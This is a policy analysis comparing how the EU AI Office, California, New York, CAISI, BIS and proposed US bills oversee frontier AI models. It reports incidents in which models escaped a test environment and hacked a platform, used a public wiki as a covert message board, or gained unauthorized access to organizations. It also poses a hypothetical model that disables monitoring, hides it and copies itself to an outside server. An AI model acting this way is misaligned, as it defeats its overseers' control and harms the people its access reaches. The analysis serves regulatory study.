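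The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce its systemic risks, secure its weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It names four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The European code treats loss of control as a danger in itself, whereas BIS had to justify the questions it proposed for developers in 2024 by the needs of the defense industry.

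Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its European AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, access models for testing, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission can also fine a developer for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. In serious cases it can restrict a model in the EU or order its withdrawal. Normally it must first hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Commerce similarly obtained commitments from Anthropic in June 2026, but only after shutting down the company's models, and without a published procedure.

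### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received one. Cornelißen reports that the Office wrote mainly to companies it had no informal contact with, and that the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

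By then the Office was already responding to the July hacking case, in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) recounts that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively.

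In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about another case, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received the report. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the case for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

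OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations, voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

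The European Commission says it is still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during a company's tests. Some lawyers think the exemption excludes them. The people cited by Stanciuc thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Act partly supports that view, since it requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks from development as well as from use. If the lawyers are right,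 the AI Office has the same gap as BIS, because a model can escape before anyone releases it.

The AI Office, which has a safety mandate, asked about containment within months of getting its powers, and no foreign adversary was involved. This fits the theory that an agency's mission shapes its work, but it is not strong evidence, because the incidents were already in the news and the Super Intelligence Force in Washington, led by the director of national intelligence, also told companies to report rogue behavior. A clearer difference is that a company can be fined for giving the AI Office a misleading answer, while the Force has no power of its own to impose such fines.

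The Office may struggle to judge the answers it gets. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

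### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The act covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

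New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold and nearly the same definition (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in operations | 10²⁵ (a presumption) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
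| Receiving office | European AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforceable from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

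In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover models that get around oversight. Every three months, these developers must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. BIS has no routine way to ask about a model that never leaves an American company, but these states require regular reports on it.

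However, the companies write the plans themselves, so a company that promises little can easily keep its promises. This is partly deliberate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain how SB 53 applies it. Companies with the most expertise choose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

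California said the hacking of Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to defeat its controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. After the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

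California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes, but does not appear to have brought a case. New York is still setting up its system. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration for large developers on November 10, and a week later the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

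Large developers will pay for New York's oversight through assessments, so the office could grow with the industry, whereas BIS cannot charge license applicants. But New York weakened its law before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final version cut maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

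### One training run under three laws

Suppose a San Francisco developer has $4 billion in annual sales and offers its models in New York and Europe. It begins a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on January 4, 2027, using 60,000 chips in Texas, each with a TPP of 16,000. At a third of full speed, the run takes about 87 days and ends around April 1.

The run passes the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations on its third day and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in early February, but the developer's duties begin earlier. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which could be before training starts. Both states' laws cover a developer from the start of training if it intends to exceed 10²⁶.

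In late February the model is doing ordinary programming work inside the company. It disables a monitoring program, hides this from the engineers and copies itself to a rented server in Ohio, but nobody is hurt. If the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, the developer must report it to California within 15 days. It must tell New York within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that such an incident occurred. If the model had copied itself without deceiving anyone, the developer would not have to report to either state. Whether it has to tell the AI Office depends on the dispute over the research exemption.

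Neither state requires a license to train or release a model, so the developer can finish training it. Before or when it releases the model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, but bad results would not automatically prevent the release. The Commission could keep the model off the European market, though the developer could still use it in California. Breaking the European rules could bring a fine of up to $120 million, or 3 percent of the developer's sales, compared with at most $1 million, or 0.025 percent, for a single violation in California.

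### A trigger for duties or a supply to cut off

These laws require developers to count the operations in a training run, and to test and report on their models if the count is above a threshold. BIS instead treats computing power as a supply that it can refuse to a buyer. If a reporting threshold is too low, some developers of harmless models do unnecessary paperwork, whereas a chip limit that is too low keeps hardware from buyers with harmless plans and makes American companies lose sales.

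A trigger also depends on the developer's cooperation. The developer in San Francisco counts its own operations and reports its own accidents, and it has a reason to be honest because it wants to sell its models in Europe and New York. A foreign army building a model in secret has no such reason. The civilian offices have no authority over its project and no intelligence service to find it. They also can't deny it chips, though BIS often can.

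BIS has no duty to ask whether a model is safe. It could license chips for the army, or for a company in a friendly country, without seeing any test results. The San Francisco developer's chips stay in Texas, so the developer doesn't need a BIS license for them.

The civilian offices could be more effective with better information about chips. The European duties depend largely on what developers report about themselves. Pour Demain and two other groups urged the EU, in an open letter summarized by Uuk, to build the capacity to verify these reports, including what they say about computing power. Cloud companies' billing records would help, as Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, but developers with their own data centers have no outside supplier to check them. BIS's inspectors could help count chips abroad, though a count would not show how long a developer had used them or for which model.

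### Training compute as a measure of danger

Critics of the thresholds say training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis of SB 53 warned that better algorithms could produce more capable and riskier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At the time, outside analysts thought only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had exceeded that figure. The latest models from China's DeepSeek had not, although CAISI's tests indicated they were far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

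If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2027 would take 10²⁶ in 2028. It would then no longer be above the American threshold, but it would stay above the European one until 2031. Developers can also train a model on a larger model's answers, and neither state's definition mentions the computation used to train the larger model. The definitions also don't count the computation a model uses to answer a question, even though more of it can improve the answer.

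A model that is easy to hijack may still lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, so DeepSeek's weakness is not conclusive evidence. More relevant is Anthropic's finding that several less capable models could spot the same software flaws as Fable 5, which suggests that dangerous hacking skills aren't limited to the top models. But Anthropic compared the models' abilities, not the computation used to train them.

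Defenders of thresholds reply that they are only a first filter for deciding which models officials should examine. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training it, when nobody can yet test what it will do. SB 53 requires California officials to consider this advantage, and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, when they review its definitions. The Act's findings also acknowledge that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and require another law.

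The incidents of 2026 support defenders of computing thresholds in one respect. The models that hacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, one of the developers whose earlier models analysts had already placed above 10²⁶ operations. California missed the incident because it had defined reportable harm too narrowly to cover it, and a lower threshold would not have brought it under the definition.

Regulators still need to replace a computing threshold used as a first filter if it misses too many dangerous models. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law and can classify individual models below it as systemic risks. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change the law's 10²⁶ threshold.

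## Proposals for an AI safety regulator in Washington

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office most like Europe's AI Office. It tests advanced models but cannot order a developer to do anything. Members of Congress have proposed giving CAISI, or a new office in the Commerce Department, the power to stop a dangerous model inside the United States. Under the leading plans, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would keep control of chip exports, so a safety regulator would have to work with BIS to use computing power for enforcement.

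### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international AI safety summit in Britain. It was part of NIST, the department's civilian standards agency, and its job was to develop tests and guidance for risks to public safety and individual rights as well as to national security. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in fiscal 2024, about 5 percent of BIS's fiscal 2025 budget.

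Security agencies took part in this work before President Trump returned to office. In November 2024, the institute set up a task force with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health to test models for national security risks.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign rivals' models and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* covered the renaming and a Senate plan from the same week to deny certain broadband money to states that did not accept a ten-year moratorium on their AI rules. Both were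 part of a wider turn against AI regulation.

The new aim was a deliberate choice, announced in public by a cabinet secretary on behalf of an elected president, whereas goal displacement in Merton's sense happens gradually. The office's work also shrank and grew again too quickly for training or culture to be the likely cause. After Anthropic released its Mythos model in 2026, the administration turned back toward testing models before release, under a new agreement with CAISI. The CHRO Association's *Trump administration reverses course, increasing oversight of AI* attributes this change to fear of large-scale cyberattacks and perhaps to the approaching midterm elections.

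The word "demonstrable" could still lead to goal displacement later. A tester can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws by letting it find some. Demonstrating in advance that a model would evade its developer's control is much harder, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. An office that has to favor demonstrable risks will tend to study those that are easy to measure, even if its staff worry more about the others.

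CAISI also has no statute of its own. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that a Commerce Secretary set it up and a later one could close it. Nor does CAISI control the government's classified tests. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the testing section of the June 2 order names the departments of Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce. The Brennan Center asked who would make the final decision on whether a model was safe to release, and nothing in CAISI's position suggests that CAISI would.

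Two bills would make the office's position more secure without making it a European-style regulator. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced the first, which would write the office into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) calls the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and gives Commerce 60 days to establish it. The second, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development.

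### Earlier plans and their choice of agency

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation in September 2023. They wanted an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models, audit them, and follow strict rules on conflicts of interest. A separate section covered export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The framework therefore assigned domestic safety regulation and export controls to different institutions. Licensing had industry support at the time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models.

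In April 2024, four senators led by Mitt Romney proposed federal oversight of models that could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. They did not treat loss of control as a separate category. They listed four possible regulators without choosing one: a committee of existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. Commerce had NIST's standards experts and BIS's licensing officers, while Energy had expertise in nuclear weapons and supercomputers. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have had to vet their customers and report to whichever body Congress chose. This would have put chips and models under one overseer, which few later plans have tried to do. The group settled on Commerce in a bill that December, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office there.

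Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The department would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including for the likelihood of loss of control, and could require developers to hand over code, training data and weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight in the meantime.

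The national laboratories are a good reason to choose the Department of Energy. They have large computers, and their scientists can judge whether an AI model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, which a civilian tester without access to secrets cannot do. But the department also builds and uses AI. In November 2025 Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. It would therefore be promoting the technology while judging its safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did with nuclear reactors.

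Another option is the Department of Homeland Security. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the department order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm".

The proposal's sponsors cited the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, an accident that involved no foreign adversary. A statute can explicitly give a security department the job of dealing with such accidents, but it is unclear whether staff used to working on borders and terrorism would do it well.

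### The FRONTIER Act's first version

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Obernolte's office, it would have established CAISI in law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. CAISI's own standards would have stayed voluntary, but it would also have licensed private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. The Washington Examiner reports that developers would have faced a penalty of $1 million per violation, for example for failing to report a hazard the auditors had found.

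The draft's treatment of state law caused most of the opposition. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but objected that it would override state safeguards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state law.

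Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more members from each party, introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* noted that this took only seven weeks. The bill covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later substantial modifications counted toward the total, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Foundation for American Innovation reported that Commerce could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, a power that BIS lacks over purely domestic work.

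A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have run the system. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objected that the bill created this post in a single line of its definitions, yet gave its holder 180 days to write the necessary regulations. An under secretary starting with no staff would have to spend much of that time hiring, probably from the same companies and the same small group of testers at CAISI.

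*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Trahan's earlier complaint that no federal agency had "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". Commerce stepped in that June by restricting Anthropic's models, though its authority to do so was far from clear.

### Three bills at the end of 2026

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. By early December it had two rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

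| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) |
| Published | Summary on November 19 | Draft text on December 2 | December 3 |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Set by the government | Approval needed for each release |
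| Power to block | Yes | Yes, plus emergency orders to halt | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Power over computing | None described | Bounds on inputs to development | None described |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a license, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing the Trump administration's existing practice. The developer would at least have a statute to cite, which Anthropic lacked in June. Senator Adam Schiff had argued in September for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026).

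A license for release would not prevent accidents that happen before the developer applies for it. For example, a model could copy itself out of a laboratory while helping engineers write code, two months before its planned release. The SAFE draft addresses this risk more directly because government evaluators would test models before the company used them internally.

The SAFE draft is also the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, emphasizes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody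 intended.

The bill's weakness is its schedule. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the main regulations would have been due by August 28, 2027. During the 18 months, the Secretary would have the power to halt a model but few of the evaluators needed to judge when to use that power, much as in June 2026.

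These proposals would have to move unusually fast to become law in the current Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a Senate vote on bills from Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then be in control, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional oversight and advises companies to prepare for inquiries. But a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

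### A limit on inputs to development

The SAFE draft's most relevant provision on computing power would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers together would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

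"Inputs" plainly covers the computation in a training run, and could also cover data, the chips a company sets aside for experiments, and the work that AI agents do on their successors. The limit would apply even to an American developer that had never exported anything. It would be the first federal power in this field designed to restrict, for safety reasons, how an American developer uses its own computing power.

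Setting the limit would be difficult because CAISI would need to know how fast a developer's methods were improving, which is among the secrets developers guard most closely. If CAISI held a developer to a threefold increase in training computation each year, a company using 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2028 could use 9 × 10²⁶ in 2029. But if better methods also cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds over that year, the 2029 run would achieve what 27 × 10²⁶ operations would have achieved in 2028, a ninefold effective increase. To keep the effective increase to threefold, CAISI would have to allow no growth in computation.

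A limit on growth in abilities avoids this calculation but depends on tests, so a company could discover only after training a model that it had exceeded the limit. A limit on computation can stop a training run before it begins, so it makes sense for the draft to allow both.

The wording that Hashim and colleagues quote does not make clear who would choose the limit. If companies set their own limits and CAISI can only hold them to those limits, a company could choose a generous one, as it can with the safety plans that California requires. CAISI would need the power to reject a proposed limit. It would also need a way to check the company's count, but the draft covers only what a developer may use, and the companies that sell and rent chips would have no reported duty to enforce the limit.

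### Private verifiers and government testers

Under FRONTIER and MONITOR, private organizations would do the testing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes would adapt better (quoted by Capitol Releases). Private verifiers can also pay salaries that a federal office cannot match.

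This market would have very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at this scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent. If five laboratories each chose and paid their own verifier, a strict firm that lost one client would lose a fifth of the market, and the other four laboratories would learn the reason. The regulator could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning verifiers to companies and collecting the fees itself. Freedman's argument would be more persuasive if the risk were spread across dozens of developers.

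Government testing has a different limit. The institute points out that a requirement to pass CAISI's assessment would work only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An understaffed office would have to either delay safe models or approve models it had barely examined. NetChoice, an industry group, warns that audits and data-sharing would expose trade secrets. If evaluators worked inside the companies, as the SAFE draft proposes, most of the sensitive material could stay there. But the evaluators would work alongside the people they were judging, and might hope to be hired by them later.

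### The case for the security agencies

BIS, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already have legal powers, investigators and access to classified information. A new regulator would take years to acquire them, and AI may advance too quickly to allow for that delay. Commerce shut down Fable within hours of its letter, under a law Congress wrote for other purposes.

Speed is the weakest part of this case, because Congress can give any regulator an emergency power, as the SAFE draft would. Delays in a civilian system usually come from hearings and written reasons. Both can come after an emergency order, as long as the order expires unless the regulator justifies it.

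The need for classified information is a better argument for relying on security agencies. Only an intelligence agency is likely to know that a particular group is trying to get help with a weapon, and the details of a nuclear or cyber test may themselves be dangerous. When Lutnick renamed CAISI, he put it in charge of unclassified evaluations. A safety regulator would need cleared staff and a legal right to other agencies' information. But classified information matters less for loss of control. To judge whether a model deceives its developer, a tester mainly needs access to the model and the developer's records, which a security clearance does not provide.

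Responsibility is also divided among the security agencies. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds addressed their appeal for a comprehensive approach to both the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked in October whether the secret testing framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which a developer that also answers to the European AI Office needs to know. Adding a regulator without removing any agency's powers would give companies another set of questions to answer. Congress could limit the duplication by requiring other agencies to use the regulator's test results or explain why not.

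Industry influence is a risk for both an AI safety regulator and BIS. A regulator overseeing five companies would depend on them for information and recruits. But BIS deals with an even more concentrated industry, since Nvidia dominates sales of the chips BIS licenses, and the allegations about the Megaspeed investigation concern industry access to the agency.

Expertise and mission favor a dedicated regulator. BIS already relies on CAISI to judge how dangerous a model is, and in an office devoted only to model safety, that work would not have to compete with chip smuggling for priority.

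### Commissioners and presidents

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted their 2023 licensing body to be independent. Congress usually makes an agency independent by creating a commission whose members the president can remove only for a stated cause. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of that commission, without claiming any such cause. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect in September 2025 while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, with three justices dissenting. A sponsor who wanted an independent AI commission could no longer safely rely on the 1935 precedent.

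This matters less for the bills of late 2026, which put their regulators inside the Commerce Department, where the president can already direct and replace the leadership. But it weakens the case for insisting on a commission. If the president can remove commissioners at will, a commission differs from a Commerce office mainly in having several members and its own staff and budget.

Congress can also add protections that do not depend on who can fire the regulator's head. It can set deadlines that courts will enforce, fund the regulator with fees from developers, require it to publish its test results and its reasons for approving a model, and forbid it to approve a model that has failed a specified test. A president could still appoint someone who applied these rules weakly, but Congress and the courts would be able to see it. By contrast, Trump revoked Biden's reporting order with one signature,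 and Lutnick could change CAISI's mission with an announcement.

### Moving or merging BIS

Until 1987, the part of Commerce that promoted American exports also licensed sensitive ones. The department then moved licensing to a separate bureau, which later became BIS. Commercial pressure on the bureau has continued because it and the export-promotion office still report to the same Secretary.

In April 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed replacing the separate licensing systems at Commerce, State and Treasury with one agency working from a single control list. The Obama administration moved many items between the existing lists and created a center to coordinate enforcement, but Congress never created the single agency. Such an agency would have seen more clearly what foreign buyers were getting, but it would have had no more power than BIS over an AI model in California.

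Moving BIS to the Defense Department would have similar limits. It might protect chip licensing from trade negotiations, because the Pentagon gains nothing from selling H200s to Alibaba. But it would put BIS and CAISI in different departments and give the most powerful control over computing to a department that buys AI. Some members of Congress would rather enlarge BIS within the Commerce Department. The *Connected Vehicle National Security Review Act* would establish by statute the BIS office that reviews foreign technology in American communications and information systems, which also drafted the 2024 rule for cloud companies. That would strengthen the bureau's domestic work, but only against foreign threats.

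Merging BIS with a safety regulator would give one agency knowledge of both chips and models. It would also put prevention and seizures in one budget, recreating the problem of the 100 staff-days. A merger would be safest if Congress gave the safety division its own money and a leader who did not report to the head of enforcement, but the two would then operate almost as separate agencies.

### Conditions from one office, enforcement by another

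The two bodies could instead stay separate and divide the work, as American law already has agencies do in other fields. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether imported food is fit to enter the country, and customs officers hold the shipments it refuses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues licenses to export reactors after the State Department gives the executive branch's view on security.

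A safety office would decide which tests an AI developer must run, how the developer must contain a model during training, and which failures it must report. The office would issue a certificate to each developer that met these conditions. BIS would then require the certificate before anyone could supply that developer with large amounts of computing power.

Suppose an American developer wants 20,000 advanced chips for a data center in Malaysia and another 20,000 for one in Texas. Under the November 2026 rule, the Malaysian chips may qualify for an exclusion because the buyer is American. BIS could try to limit the exclusion to developers with a certificate, relying on the foreign policy purpose in the Export Control Reform Act.

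To control the Texas chips, Congress would have to pass a new law that bars sellers and cloud companies from supplying more than a set amount of computing power to a developer without a certificate, and lets BIS enforce this inside the United States. The law would also need to cover chips the developer already owned, probably through a direct order to stop using them. Without these two provisions, the split would only improve the safety conditions on exports.

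Now suppose the developer's model copies itself to an outside server during training. The developer reports this to the safety office, which suspends the certificate the same day. BIS tells the cloud companies to cut off the developer's large training jobs and sends inspectors to the Texas site to confirm that the run has stopped. The safety office examines the model and says what the developer must fix. BIS would only have to determine whether the run had stopped, which its inspectors could learn to do with technical help, and would leave the question of whether the model was dangerous to the safety office.

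Each office would have a veto over its own subject. BIS could refuse chips to a certified company that it suspected of smuggling, but could not approve sales to an uncertified one. In export licensing, an agency that misses its deadline is treated as having no objection. The safety office's silence should not count as approval, because a shortage of testers would then lead to companies being certified without testing. Companies would reasonably complain that an underfunded office could halt their work by doing nothing, so Congress would also have to set fees large enough to hire the testers.

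This arrangement fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's findings about dividing work between people. BIS would handle problems that are easy to count, such as unlicensed deliveries and missing chips, and the safety office would make the judgments that are hard to measure. Biber's warning about closely connected tasks also applies, because someone has to settle disputes between the two offices. If both were in Commerce, the Secretary would do so. The Secretary might want to waive a certificate during trade talks, much as the administration reversed itself on the H20 chip in 2025. Congress could require any decision by the Secretary to overrule the safety office to be in writing, with reasons that go to Congress at once and become public within a fixed time.
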